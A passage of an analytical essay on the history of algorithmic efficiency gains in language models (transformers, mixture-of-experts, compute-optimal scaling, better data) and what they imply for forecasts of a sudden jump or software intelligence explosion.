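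Even this gain may not survive fine-tuning. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, report that beyond a certain amount of pretraining data, models trained with AdamW do better after fine-tuning than those trained with Muon. The reversal came at fewer tokens per parameter in larger models. Replacing the standard optimiser thus multiplies efficiency by between 1.1 and 2, but possibly by less than 1 when measured after fine-tuning.

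### Model recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025

The most direct measurement of the background rate comes from an experiment published in September 2026, which compared whole recipes instead of single components. It combined publicly documented model recipes from 2019 to 2025, from GPT-2 to the Allen Institute for AI's open model OLMo-2, with public text collections from the same years. These collections ranged from OpenWebText, which contains pages linked by Reddit users, to UltraFineWeb, which selects the most useful pages from a far larger web crawl.

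The experimenters trained the combinations with 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP and looked for the best split of each compute budget between model size and amount of training text. They compared the models by their average score on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions. Loss was unsuitable because it depends on how closely the training text resembles the test text. From the scores, they calculated how much less compute a newer recipe or dataset needed to match an older one.

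Over six years, at 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data gave a 12.0-fold gain (1.51-fold a year) and better model recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain (1.24-fold a year). The model figure is unusually close to a pure background rate of ordinary improvement. GPT-2 and OLMo-2 are both dense transformers, so the comparison leaves out mixture-of-experts and the move from LSTMs to transformers. Every recipe also used its best split of compute, so the comparison leaves out the 2022 correction to that split.

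Here again, the gains do not multiply. Multiplying the two totals would give 44, but the experimenters measured a joint improvement of 1.57-fold a year, which compounds to about 15. They describe the two kinds of progress as mostly independent because adding a model effect to a data effect explains 88% of the variation in test scores. But gains that add up in test scores need not multiply in compute, since each further point may take a different amount of compute to gain.

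Several of the experimenters' caveats suggest that 1.24 is too low for frontier models. Some changes between 2019 and 2025 were meant to keep very large runs stable or to handle long passages, and neither matters much at 10¹⁹ FLOP. Others made finished models cheaper to run, which the experiment did not measure. Every run used GPT-2's tokenizer, so the estimate also excludes gains from better tokenizers. The team tuned mainly the learning rate, and in one comparison at the largest budget, a newer recipe did worse than GPT-2's.

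The advantage of data over models may also be smaller at the frontier. A small model can absorb little, so it gains a lot from careful filtering, but a large one may do better with more text of lower quality. Heavy filtering can leave so little text that a developer has to repeat it many times. The measured gains also depend on the tests. The Pile, which includes scientific papers, computer code and patents, did much worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because the tests use ordinary English prose. Programming tests might have ranked the two differently.

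Other evidence on data gives a similar range. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison of datasets at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP. Most older web collections in it were within a factor of three of one another, while the new dataset it introduced was ten times as efficient. Gundlach and colleagues left data out of their total of 3,360 because the estimates were too uncertain. Ho and colleagues measured loss on fixed texts, so their estimate probably also misses much of the benefit of choosing better training text.

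### The falling cost of matching GPT-2

A well-known cost comparison reflects both all these improvements and cheaper hardware. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 of Google's TPU chips for a week, at a cost of about $43,000 ($8 per chip-hour). By early 2026, Andrej Karpathy's open program nanochat could match GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests after three hours of training on eight GPUs, for about $73, a roughly 600-fold drop in cost over seven years.

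*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the 600 might be the product of a factor of six from cheaper hardware, five from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from software that uses the hardware better, and eight from better data. Only the hardware factor has a separate source, Epoch AI's estimate that computation per dollar improves by 30% a year. The essay offers the other three as a plausible split, and many other splits would also give 600. Its estimate of all progress in learning algorithms since 2018, apart from the transformer and compute-optimal scaling, is similarly loose, and rose from between threefold and fivefold to about tenfold after readers pointed out techniques the first version had missed.

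The software factor drew objections too. One commenter listed large training runs from 2019 to 2025 that all used between 30% and 55% of their chips' peak speed, which implies a gain of less than twofold. The essay's response is that engineers must keep improving the software just to hold that percentage steady as chips get faster and clusters grow. Its guesses for algorithms and data, spread over seven years, come to 1.26-fold and 1.35-fold a year. The algorithms figure is very close to the 1.24-fold measured later that year, but it only weakly confirms that measurement because it was a guess.

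### Compute multipliers inside laboratories

Leading AI companies do not publish most of their methods, so public recipes may understate how fast the frontier moves. Amodei wrote in 2025 that every frontier company regularly finds many improvements, which he calls "compute multipliers". He describes these as often small (about 1.2x), sometimes medium (about 2x) and occasionally very large (about 10x). He cites a 2020 paper by his team that put the total gain at 1.68x per year, and guesses that it is now about 4x.

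The first number matches the 16-month halving time that Hernandez and Brown measured in image recognition, so it is not a measurement of language models. No published data supports the second. To reach a fourfold gain each year, a company would need two medium multipliers or about eight small ones, and their gains would have to multiply fully. If companies test each idea separately and multiply the results, they could overstate their progress in the same way the ablations do.

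The essay calls the fourfold rate implausible, because it would compound to about 16,000 over seven years, and suggests that some gains may be double counted. Suppose a company buys more chips, the share of their peak speed that it can use drops from 60% to 40%, and its engineers then restore it to 60%. Someone inside the company might record a multiplier of 1.5, but an outsider would see only that the company has more compute. A commenter objects that Amodei meant only the current rate, which could be faster than in earlier years. That reading fits the wording better, since Amodei says that progress has probably sped up. Amodei also counts better use of hardware, which most studies of training FLOP leave out, so part of the disagreement is about definitions.

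| Source | Improvements covered | Period | Total gain | Yearly factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, fitted curves | Four parts of the transformer recipe | 2017–2023 | 1.33 | 1.05 | Measured |
| Gundlach and colleagues, training curves | The same four parts | 2017–2023 | 2.7 | 1.18 | Measured |
| Crossed recipes and datasets | Model recipes | 2019–2025 | 3.7 | 1.24 | Measured |
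| Crossed recipes and datasets | Data | 2019–2025 | 12.0 | 1.51 | Measured |
| Crossed recipes and datasets | Both together | 2019–2025 | 15 | 1.57 | Measured |
| *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* | Learning algorithms | 2019–2026 | 5 | 1.26 | Guess |
| Amodei | All compute multipliers | 2025 | not given | 4 | Guess |

All the measured rates are well below the threefold a year that Ho and colleagues estimated from published models. They come from runs with less than a thousandth of the compute of a 2023 frontier model, so they would barely reflect any gain that grows with scale. The best-supported background rates are therefore about 1.2-fold a year for model design and 1.6-fold with data included, though both may be too low for the largest runs. A tenfold gain equals nearly 11 years of progress at the first rate, five years at the second, and 20 months at Amodei's.

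## Do the gains look like steps or a smooth trend?

Among the changes with an estimated compute saving, only the move from LSTMs to transformers is large enough to be a plausible step. Whether it counts as one depends mainly on how fast everything else was improving. The table converts each gain into years of progress at two rates. The faster rate, 2.83-fold a year, comes from Ho and colleagues' estimate that compute requirements for language models halve every eight months. The slower rate, 1.24-fold a year, is how fast model recipes improved in small training runs between 2019 and 2025.

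| Innovation | Kind of evidence | Gain | Compute (FLOP) | Reference algorithm | Years at 2.83× | Years at 1.24× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep networks for images | Contest record | unknown | unknown | Hand-designed features | – | – |
| Transformer | Fit to published models | 9.6 | 10²⁵ | Mostly recurrent networks | 2.2 | 11 |
| Transformer | Fixed target in translation | 9 | 1.6 × 10¹⁹ | GNMT, an LSTM system | 2.1 | 10 |
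| Transformer | Side-by-side training, loss of 5.3 | 7.9 | 10¹⁵ | Plain LSTM | 2.0 | 10 |
| Transformer | Side-by-side training, loss of 4.4 | 29 | 3 × 10¹⁶ | Plain LSTM | 3.2 | 16 |
| Transformer | Extrapolation to 2017 budgets | 77 | 3 × 10¹⁸ | Plain LSTM | 4.2 | 20 |
| Transformer, scaled by the 2020 rule | Extrapolation to 2023 budgets | 352 | 1.3 × 10²² | Plain LSTM | 5.6 | 27 |
| Compute-optimal scaling | Calculation from fitted curves | 3.7 | 1.3 × 10²² | The 2020 rule | 1.3 | 6 |
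| Compute-optimal scaling | Same, for models developers really built | about 2 | 3 × 10²³ to 2.5 × 10²⁴ | Practice before 2022 | 0.7 | 3 |
| Mixture-of-experts | Matched runs, equal total parameters | 1.4 | 9 × 10²⁰ | Dense transformer | 0.3 | 2 |
| Mixture-of-experts | Matched runs, total parameters free | 5 to 7 | 5 × 10²¹ | Dense transformer | 1.5 to 1.9 | 7 to 9 |
| Normalisation before each block | Ablation | 1.87 | 1.6 × 10¹⁵ | Transformer with the older part | 0.6 | 3 |

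AlexNet's row has no figure in years because the contest recorded errors but not compute. AI Impacts estimated that AlexNet's lead equaled three to six years of earlier progress in error rates. A comparison with hand-designed programs alone gives 10 to 17 years.

### Why the two rates disagree

The transformer's 77-fold gain equals about four years of progress at the faster rate and about twenty at the slower one, but neither is a good background rate.

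The faster rate covers all progress in published language models, including the jump being compared with it. Dividing a jump by this rate therefore can't give more than nine years, the length of the record, unless other methods became worse. Even if a single innovation had produced the whole 22,000-fold gain in one day and nothing else had improved in the nine years, the result would still be nine years.

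If the transformer contributed a factor of 77 to the 22,000-fold gain, the other improvements multiply to about 290, or 1.9-fold a year. At that rate, a 77-fold gain takes seven years, longer than it would at the rate that includes the transformer. This correction is rough because the 77 and the 22,000 come from studies that measured different things.

The slower rate excludes the transformer, but it comes from small training runs, which would miss most of any gain that grows with scale. It also covers the years after 2019, while testing for a step requires the rate before 2017, which Ho and colleagues could not determine. With better training text included, the same experiment gives a rate of 1.57-fold a year, at which a 77-fold gain takes just under ten years.

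Seven to ten years therefore seems a better guess than four or twenty, if the 77 is right. The largest gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured directly, 29-fold, comes to between five and seven years at the same two corrected rates.

### How one change of slope can look like continuous invention

Whether efficiency shows an upward trend can depend on the choice of reference algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. The efficiency of these models rises by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs. The same models show no rise when measured against dense transformers, because the calculation assumes a constant twofold gain from mixture-of-experts.

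The rise comes from the steeper slope of the transformer's scaling curve. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the published curves give a yearly rise of 48% starting from the LSTM's budget and 73% starting from the transformer's. The reported 63% lies between them. At that rate, the gain compounds to a factor of 19 over six years, even with no new ideas after the first year.

Developers with different compute budgets would therefore have seen different patterns of progress over the same decade. Gundlach's team estimate that the methods they reviewed give a total gain of perhaps 20-fold at 10¹⁶ FLOP, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would deliver in ten years. A developer who kept training models with that much compute would have got most of the gain when they switched to transformers and little afterwards.

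Studies based on test scores face the same ambiguity. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* treats a model's capability as a linear function of the logarithm of its training compute, with slope k and intercept b. Its main estimate assumes that better methods raise b, which adds the same amount of capability at every level of compute. If they raise k instead, the benefit grows with compute. An analyst who assumes a fixed slope would then mistake a single increase in k, followed by ever larger training runs, for a long series of increases in b.

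### What translation researchers saw in 2017

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer as a translation system, so translation is the best record of how large the advance looked at the time. Researchers scored systems by BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely a translation's word sequences match those in human translations. The table gives scores for English to German on a 2014 test set. An ensemble combines the predictions of several separately trained networks.

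| System | Year | BLEU | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning phrase-based system | 2014 | 20.7 | not given |
| GNMT, Google's LSTM system | 2016 | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |
| ConvS2S, a convolutional network | 2017 | 25.2 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| LSTM with mixture-of-experts | 2017 | 26.0 | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ |
| ConvS2S ensemble | 2017 | 26.4 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ |
| Transformer, base model | 2017 | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
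| Transformer, big model | 2017 | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |
| Big transformer, improved training | 2018 | 29.3 | not given |

The 2014 score comes from *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (2015) and the 2018 score from *Scaling Neural Machine Translation* (2018). The best score rose by about 1.9 points a year between 2014 and the spring of 2017. The big transformer beat the best earlier ensemble by 2.0 points, a quality gain equal to a little over one year of progress at that rate. Its lead from English to French was only half a point (41.8 against 41.3), and the base transformer scored 38.1, below every rival that Vaswani and colleagues listed. A year later, better training of the same design added 1.4 points in French, more than the transformer's original lead.

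These differences are approximate because BLEU depends on how the evaluator splits the text into words. The 2018 German result drops from 29.3 to 28.6 under a standardised procedure, and that drop is almost as large as the year's gain.

The compute saving was more impressive. In translation into German, the base transformer outscored ConvS2S with a third of the compute, the mixture-of-experts LSTM with a sixth, and GNMT with a seventh. Because it also translated better, these factors of three to seven are lower bounds on the gain. It used 23 times less compute than the ConvS2S ensemble, but averaging several networks takes a lot of compute for the improvement it brings. Vaswani and colleagues estimated compute from training time and chip speed, so part of the measured saving probably comes from the transformer keeping its chips busier.

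Bounds of three to seven need not contradict the extrapolated 77, because the transformer's rivals in 2017 had already improved on the plain LSTM by using attention, convolution or mixture-of-experts. Attention had been an add-on to recurrent networks for several years. The 2015 paper reports that adding one form of it to an LSTM raised the score by 2.8 points, more than the transformer's lead over the best earlier system, although the 2015 starting point was much weaker. Much of the difference between a modern transformer and a plain LSTM therefore predates 2017.

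Language modelling switched to transformers quickly, and both OpenAI's GPT-2 and Nvidia's Megatron-LM used them by 2019. But the speed of the switch is weak evidence of how many FLOPs transformers saved, because parallel training was reason enough to change. The big transformer trained in three and a half days on eight GPUs.

### Three readings of the record

Progress may be a smooth trend made of many increments. The best evidence for this is the experiment that crossed recipes with datasets, which found substantial gains over six years without any famous invention. The translation scores also fit this reading, as does the transformer's design, which combined attention, residual connections, layer normalisation and the Adam optimiser, all of which already existed. But ordinary improvements at the measured rates cannot account for the historical total of 22,000-fold in nine years. At 1.57-fold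 a year, they would compound to about 60-fold. Either the historical total is far too high, or some improvements were larger than the ordinary ones.

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress came mostly from rare, large transitions and looks "more punctuated than smooth exponential trends would suggest". In their reconstruction, the change from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 72% of all gains up to 2023 on a logarithmic scale, and compute-optimal scaling brings the share to 88%. Everything else they counted, including mixture-of-experts, together gives only a 2.6-fold gain. However, the 352-fold gain they attribute to the change to transformers applies at 2023 compute budgets. It was not available in 2017, when the largest improvement over good translation systems was several-fold at equal quality. Compute-optimal scaling did arrive all at once, but in practice it improved efficiency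 only about twofold.

The remaining possibility is that the slope changed, so that gains were modest at first and grew with compute budgets. The diverging curves for LSTMs and transformers support this, as do similar curves in speech. The gain from mixture-of-experts also grew with compute over the tested range. Error rates around AlexNet followed a similar pattern over time, with a fast fall that continued after 2012.

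If the fitted curves hold, the transformer was already well ahead in 2017, because the curves cross below 10¹³ FLOP, a trivial amount of compute by then. About 60% of the logarithmic gain at a 2023 compute budget was already available at a 2017 budget, and the rest came with six years of growth in compute. The split is the same whichever model's compute the calculation starts from.

The transformer is therefore best described as a jump followed by a steeper slope, though the jump is better established. Side-by-side runs and comparisons of the compute used for translation both show an immediate gain of several-fold or more. The later growth in that gain is an extrapolation, and modernised LSTMs might have shared part of it. The evidence is thinner for the other three changes. The gain from mixture-of-experts seems to have grown as developers learned to build sparser models, while AlexNet could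 be a step or the first point of a faster trend.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky on broken trends

Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI on training models from human feedback, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, debated in 2021 whether advances like these break trends. Christiano expected steady progress wherever many people compete on a valuable problem, because they soon find the easy improvements. He expected big jumps mostly in neglected areas. Yudkowsky thought that a line of research could stay neglected until shortly before it overtook everything else.

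Yudkowsky asked whether Christiano's view allowed for an invention like the transformer, without which a later translation system would not work at all. Christiano replied that transformers hardly show on a graph of translation quality against time, and that a new architecture that halves training time is normal for the field. The BLEU scores support his first claim, but the compute figures fit the second less well, since even their lower bounds exceed a factor of two.

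Yudkowsky answered that an early technique for training deep networks would not show on such a graph either, yet nobody could reproduce modern results with only the methods that came before it. An invention can be worth one year of progress when it appears and still be a precondition for much of what follows. It is uncertain whether the transformer was such a precondition, because a 7-billion-parameter LSTM has since matched a transformer, although the LSTM borrowed most of the transformer's surrounding design.

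They also discussed EfficientZero, a then-new program that learned Atari games from only 100,000 frames. Yudkowsky first presented it as a possible refutation of Christiano's view, but an outside estimate then put its advantage over the previous system at about fourfold. Christiano guessed that the two preceding years had brought improvements of about fourfold and twofold, so another fourfold gain did not break the trend. Yudkowsky conceded the point and partly blamed himself for not allowing for the overstatement of exciting results. He said a tenfold improvement could have supported his picture of sudden jumps; estimates of the transformer's gain fall both above and below tenfold.

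In the discussion afterwards, one participant suggested that new ideas usually change the rate of progress rather than its level, because the first version is barely better than the old method. Christiano thought the first version is usually worse, so observers can watch two smooth curves approach each other and cross. Neural translation followed that pattern. In 2015 an LSTM with attention scored 19.0 against 20.7 for the best phrase-based system, and a year later GNMT was well ahead. The first published version of the transformer, by contrast, was already better than the older methods, though Vaswani and colleagues mention trying countless variants before publication, which outsiders could not see. The transformer is also not a clean test of Christiano's rule about crowded fields, because he considered language modelling far less competitive in 2016 than in 2021.

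### How often other technologies jump

Trends from a wider range of fields help show how unusual a step would be. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated substantially in 2020, examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, from ship size to particle accelerators. For each new record, it extended the earlier trend and estimated how many years early the record had come. It classed jumps of ten to 100 years as moderate and those of at least 100 years as large, and called a jump "robust" if it clearly departed from any plausible continuation of the trend.

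*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) identifies ten events that caused large, robust jumps in the trends it surveyed, including the first transatlantic telegraph, nuclear weapons and a high-temperature superconductor. At least one such jump occurred in 32% of the trends, and these jumps accounted for an average of 14% of a trend's total progress. The two AI trends in the survey, image recognition and chess, had no jump equal to even ten years of progress at the previous rate.

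By this standard, none of the table's estimates for the four changes is a large jump. The transformer would be a moderate jump if prior progress had been 1.24-fold a year, but too small to count if it had been 2.83-fold. The survey's results also depend on the assumed trend. The SS Great Eastern, an enormous steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes had been growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if growth had been accelerating towards a limit, as the earlier data suggest.

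The 32% is at best an upper bound, because AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. The online essay *a prior for technological discontinuities* found apparently big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. If a third of these survived closer study, the rate would be four in 50, or 8%, and the essay suggests even that may be too high. The one-third is a guess, but a rate nearer 8% than 32% seems reasonable for a technology picked without hindsight.

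The link between jumps and changes in the rate of progress is more relevant to transformers. Grace counted 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, the highest temperature at which any known material superconducts rose by 0.41 degrees a year until the discovery of a new ceramic in 1987, and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace calls this link a quick observation that needs checking. If it is right, a jump followed by faster progress is a common pattern in technology and not peculiar to neural networks.

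### Hindsight, gaps in the record and jumps in ability

All four changes are on the list because they succeeded. Most other proposed modifications to the transformer made no meaningful difference, so the average gain from a promising new design is much smaller than the gains in the table. Hindsight may also exaggerate how much good methods depend on scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have found algorithms that work best with large budgets precisely because budgets were growing. If budgets had stayed flat, they might have looked for methods that help small runs and found more of them.

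Gaps in the record can hide a jump or create the appearance of one. With only the German scores for 2014 and 2018, translation seems to improve by a steady 2.2 points a year, with no visible jump from the transformer. With only the single-model scores of GNMT and the big transformer, the whole 3.8-point gain seems to come from the transformer, although ConvS2S and the mixture-of-experts LSTM had already achieved 1.4 points of it. AI Impacts found two apparent leaps of over a thousand years of progress each in eighteenth-century cotton gins, but suspects that they reflect missing records of earlier machines.

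A jump in efficiency also differs in size from a jump in ability. Models were improving through larger budgets as well as better methods. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year and methods improve 1.24-fold, a developer's effective compute grows about fivefold a year. A sudden 77-fold gain then puts the field 2.7 years ahead of its trend in effective compute, compared with the twenty years that better methods alone would take to produce the same gain. At the faster rate for methods, the lead is 1.8 years. This helps explain how a large saving in compute could look like a single good year in translation scores.

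Gradual improvement can also look like a step when a task has a threshold. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the speed of the fastest ocean liners, but it could not cross an ocean. Aeroplanes improved for 16 years without affecting the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing. By the time they could fly the necessary 1,600 miles or so, they were also much faster, and the first non-stop flight was about four times as fast as the best liner.

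Yudkowsky similarly thought the innovation to watch for is one that turns an impossible step into one that only takes a lot of computing power. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates a related point with an imaginary AI whose effective IQ triples every year. The rise from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a minor journal, while the rise from 66 to 200 transforms society, yet the two increases look identical on a logarithmic graph. Compute-equivalent gain is also a logarithmic measure, so it can show that efficiency rose smoothly, but not which increase will carry a model past a threshold that people care about.

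## What the record implies for a sudden jump from a new paradigm

Forecasters use this record to judge what will happen when researchers, human or artificial, find a successor to today's methods. If the large innovations of the past were gradual improvements, the successor will probably be one too, and extending the trend will give a roughly correct forecast. If some were sudden jumps, that forecast misses the chance of several years of progress arriving within months. The transformer is best described as a jump followed by a steeper slope, so it doesn't fit neatly into either case.

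In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Tom Davidson, who led the 2023 paper on compute-equivalent gain, predicts that AI systems able to substantially advance AI research will invent techniques as important as mixture-of-experts, and probably some as important as the transformer.

### How much four cases can show

If the four changes were a random sample of major innovations and only the transformer was a step, the 95% confidence interval for the share of such innovations that were steps would run from under 1% to 81%. If none of the four was a step, the interval would still reach 60%.

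All four innovations succeeded, so they are a better guide to the most successful innovation of the next decade than to a typical one. They are also not independent, because compute-optimal scaling corrected a rule for sizing transformers, and today's mixture-of-experts models are transformers. AlexNet is the closest parallel to a new paradigm because only it displaced a different kind of method, hand-designed features, but it is also the only case without a compute-equivalent gain.

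All three language-model cases concern pretraining, but reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers may also belong on the list. It taught models to reason at length before answering, and James Tillman of Forethought calls it probably the greatest single leap in AI performance of the last few years. Epoch AI's newsletter estimates that early reasoning models brought a roughly tenfold gain on tests of science and mathematics. That equals one year of progress at the newsletter's best guess for the overall rate, or 2.2 years if compute requirements halve every eight months. Tillman suspects that this gain also depends on scale, since a model has to solve some problems unaided before training can reinforce its successes. No published experiment has measured how the gain varies with compute.

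### Finding a scale-dependent method late

The size of a jump depends partly on when researchers find the new method. A scale-independent method worth a factor of three today will still be worth a factor of three in two years. But as Tillman points out, a scale-dependent method worth a factor of three today might be worth a factor of 100 if researchers find it only after budgets have grown. The gain would then arrive all at once instead of building up gradually.

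Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that the transformer's efficiency gain was about 77-fold at 2017 compute budgets and 352-fold at 2023 budgets. If nobody had thought of the transformer until 2023, developers would have received the full 352-fold gain at once. If effective compute otherwise grows fivefold a year, a 77-fold gain puts the field 2.7 years ahead of its trend and a 352-fold gain puts it 3.6 years ahead, so the six-year delay would have enlarged the jump by only about one year of progress. Using the curves for a modern transformer with its own budget held fixed, the gains are 134-fold and 3,600-fold, and the delay would have enlarged the jump by two years of progress.

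Even these figures probably overstate the effect, because they are based on the assumption that developers would have kept using a plain LSTM for six more years. Researchers would almost certainly have modified it in that time, and redesigned LSTMs have since kept up with transformers.

Tillman also doubts that a good method can stay hidden for long, because its advantage grows with budgets until even a careless version beats a well-tuned older method. In Tillman's illustration, a badly built transformer in 2026 might be only 100 times as efficient as an LSTM instead of 1,000 times, but nobody would overlook even the smaller gain.

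By a rough estimate from the fitted curves, the transformer's steeper slope adds 48% to 73% a year to its lead over the LSTM when budgets grow 4.1-fold a year. A new method with the same difference in slope, starting from no advantage, would take 8 to 11 years to build up a 77-fold lead. If no one tried it at scale for two years, its lead would grow to a factor of two or three. For delay alone to produce a huge gain, either the difference in slope would have to be much larger or the method would have to go untried at scale for most of a decade.

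The second condition could hold. Large tests are expensive, so a developer may drop an idea after a small test and never learn how it would have done in a large one. Epoch AI's newsletter suggests that training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason would probably have been a waste of effort, even though the technique became very important at the scale of GPT-4 and GPT-5.

Policy could also lengthen the delay. The proposal AI 2040 would let the largest training runs grow from 10²⁶ FLOP to 10³² by 2035 while slowing research on algorithms. If the older method's budget grew a millionfold in this way, a newer method with the transformer's advantage in slope would multiply its lead by about 48. Tillman expects the restraint on research to fail because larger runs would make the better methods increasingly obvious.

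### The software intelligence explosion and the parameter r

The argument so far assumes that compute keeps growing, but a sudden jump could also happen without new chips. If AI systems could do all the work of AI researchers, they could find better algorithms. The same hardware could then run smarter or more numerous AIs, which could find still better algorithms. If each round came faster than the last, the result would be a software intelligence explosion. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* describes wide disagreement among experts. Some expect several years of progress within one year, while others think something will block the loop.

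In many models of this process, the outcome depends on a parameter called r, which measures the returns to research. Doubling all the research effort to date multiplies algorithmic efficiency by 2 to the power r. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives the usual way to estimate it:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research input

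Algorithmic efficiency and total research can both be measured in doublings a year, and r is the first rate divided by the second. In the simplest model, AI systems do research in proportion to algorithmic efficiency, and each doubling of total research takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 12 months and r is 1.5, the next two take 8.5 and 6 months. If r is 0.9, they take 12.9 and 13.8 months. The doublings get faster only when r is above 1. The model is crude, partly because a method that lets an AI be trained with less compute may not let it run with less.

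Methods whose gains grow with scale can make estimates of r too high. Davidson illustrates this with invented numbers in which mixture-of-experts improves efficiency 1.1-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP and fourfold at 10²⁵ FLOP. If developers adopt the method early and then enlarge their training runs, an analyst looking back will credit research with the fourfold gain, although most of it came from extra compute. Compute barely grows during a software intelligence explosion, so a similar discovery would bring only the 1.1-fold gain.

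Tillman estimates the size of the effect from the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper. Efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 with compute growing as it actually did, but only 155-fold with compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Those are gains of 3.5-fold and 1.9-fold a year, so holding compute constant gives about half as many doublings. Almost all of the 155-fold gain comes from the switch from LSTMs to transformers. In a September 2026 Forethought essay on data, Davidson accepts that progress might be half as fast at constant compute. This would halve r, which Davidson thought could very plausibly block an explosion.

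### Ho's case and Davidson's reply

Anson Ho argued for lower odds in Epoch AI's newsletter in February 2026. Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, and some are based on efficiency tripling every year. Ho's best guess is now tenfold a year, which by itself would raise r. (Ho writes "several-fold", but under the logarithmic definition, going from threefold to tenfold only about doubles r.) In the other direction, the same models overstate the contribution of research because they don't account for how much of the measured progress came from larger training runs.

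Ho sees ways around this obstacle. AI researchers might find methods that help greatly at a fixed budget, or build better training data and practice tasks. Ho suspects that such methods are hard to find, since otherwise people would already have found them, but notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. After studying the evidence, Ho considers an explosion less likely than before, and puts the chance of an efficiency gain of five orders of magnitude in a single year at about 15%. *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* treats Gundlach and colleagues' results as strong evidence that an explosion is unlikely or would be quite slow.

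Davidson replied in November 2026 that the correction depends on how one measures progress. In another example with invented numbers, a company trains its best model of 2025 with 10²⁵ FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the 2026 model, so the company records a 3.3-fold gain. To remove the effect of the extra compute, it should train a model with the 2026 methods and only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that smaller model, the corrected gain is 2.5-fold.

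The correction removes about a quarter of the measured progress, counted in doublings, which is less than Tillman's figure of half. The table converts the gains into r using another invented assumption, that research input doubles every year.

| Source of the gain | Training compute | Gain per year | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues' fit to published models | Growing | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| Tillman's figures, 2017–2025 | Growing | 3.5 | 1.8 |
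| Tillman's figures, 2017–2025 | Fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Davidson's invented example | Tripling | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| Davidson's invented example | Fixed at 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.5 | 1.3 |

The correction is small because a company that compares successive models changes its reference algorithm every time, so only one year's growth in compute can inflate the gain. The fitted curves for LSTMs and transformers show the same pattern. A developer who switched in 2017 and used 4.1 times as much compute for the new model would have recorded a 232-fold gain instead of a 134-fold one. Measured in doublings, this overstates progress by about a tenth. Comparing the 2017 LSTM with a 2023 transformer gives a 3,600-fold gain, and about 40% of those doublings come from extra compute.

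Davidson's reply is persuasive about the tenfold yearly gains that companies are rumoured to see internally, provided that they measure them as Davidson guesses they do. It is less persuasive about estimates of r based on models published over many years. One reader of *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* also doubts that the fit to these models is inflated. The fit includes many models from after 2018 trained with different amounts of compute, so it should have found little progress if later models were no better at equal compute. That is right in principle, but the reader concedes that date and compute rise together so closely in the data that the fit can barely separate their effects.

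Holding compute fixed could also limit what researchers discover. Tillman pictures algorithms in separate pools, each of which opens once compute budgets are large enough for its algorithms to become useful. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) raises the concern that automated researchers may have small experiment budgets. If so, they might exhaust the open pools and never reach the next one. Davidson's correction cannot capture this effect because it covers only methods that people have already found. But the same picture allows for a later explosion. One that began at 10³² FLOP could draw on many algorithms that are out of reach at 10²⁷, and past rates of discovery would be a poor guide to how good they are.

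A company could settle part of the dispute by training its new methods at the previous year's scale and publishing the result, as Davidson asks. Until one does, scale-dependence is a good reason to lower estimates of r by somewhere between a small amount and half.

### Small refinements as an argument for sudden takeoff

Steve Byrnes draws a more dramatic conclusion from the same record in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He expects a new paradigm to replace language models, followed by a sudden takeoff to superintelligence. He takes the small gains from refinements since the transformer, which he puts at less than about tenfold, as a sign that machine learning researchers quickly get close to the best efficiency their hardware and data allow. If so, a new paradigm would go from barely working to nearly its best in a short time, without a long period of refinement to give warning.

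The premise resembles a 2018 claim by Paul Christiano, who otherwise expects steady progress. He suggested that 20 good graduate students from 1990, given the hardware, software tools and data of 2017, could plausibly come close to the best results of the day within three years. Byrnes adds that the paradigm he expects would not depend on training data for its abilities and would need very little compute, so researchers could test ideas much faster than with language models.

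Byrnes does not consider the analogy strong evidence and leaves open whether image recognition is different. It is somewhat different, since the compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy fell 44-fold in the seven years after AlexNet. Most of the savings therefore came well after the new paradigm had been shown to work.

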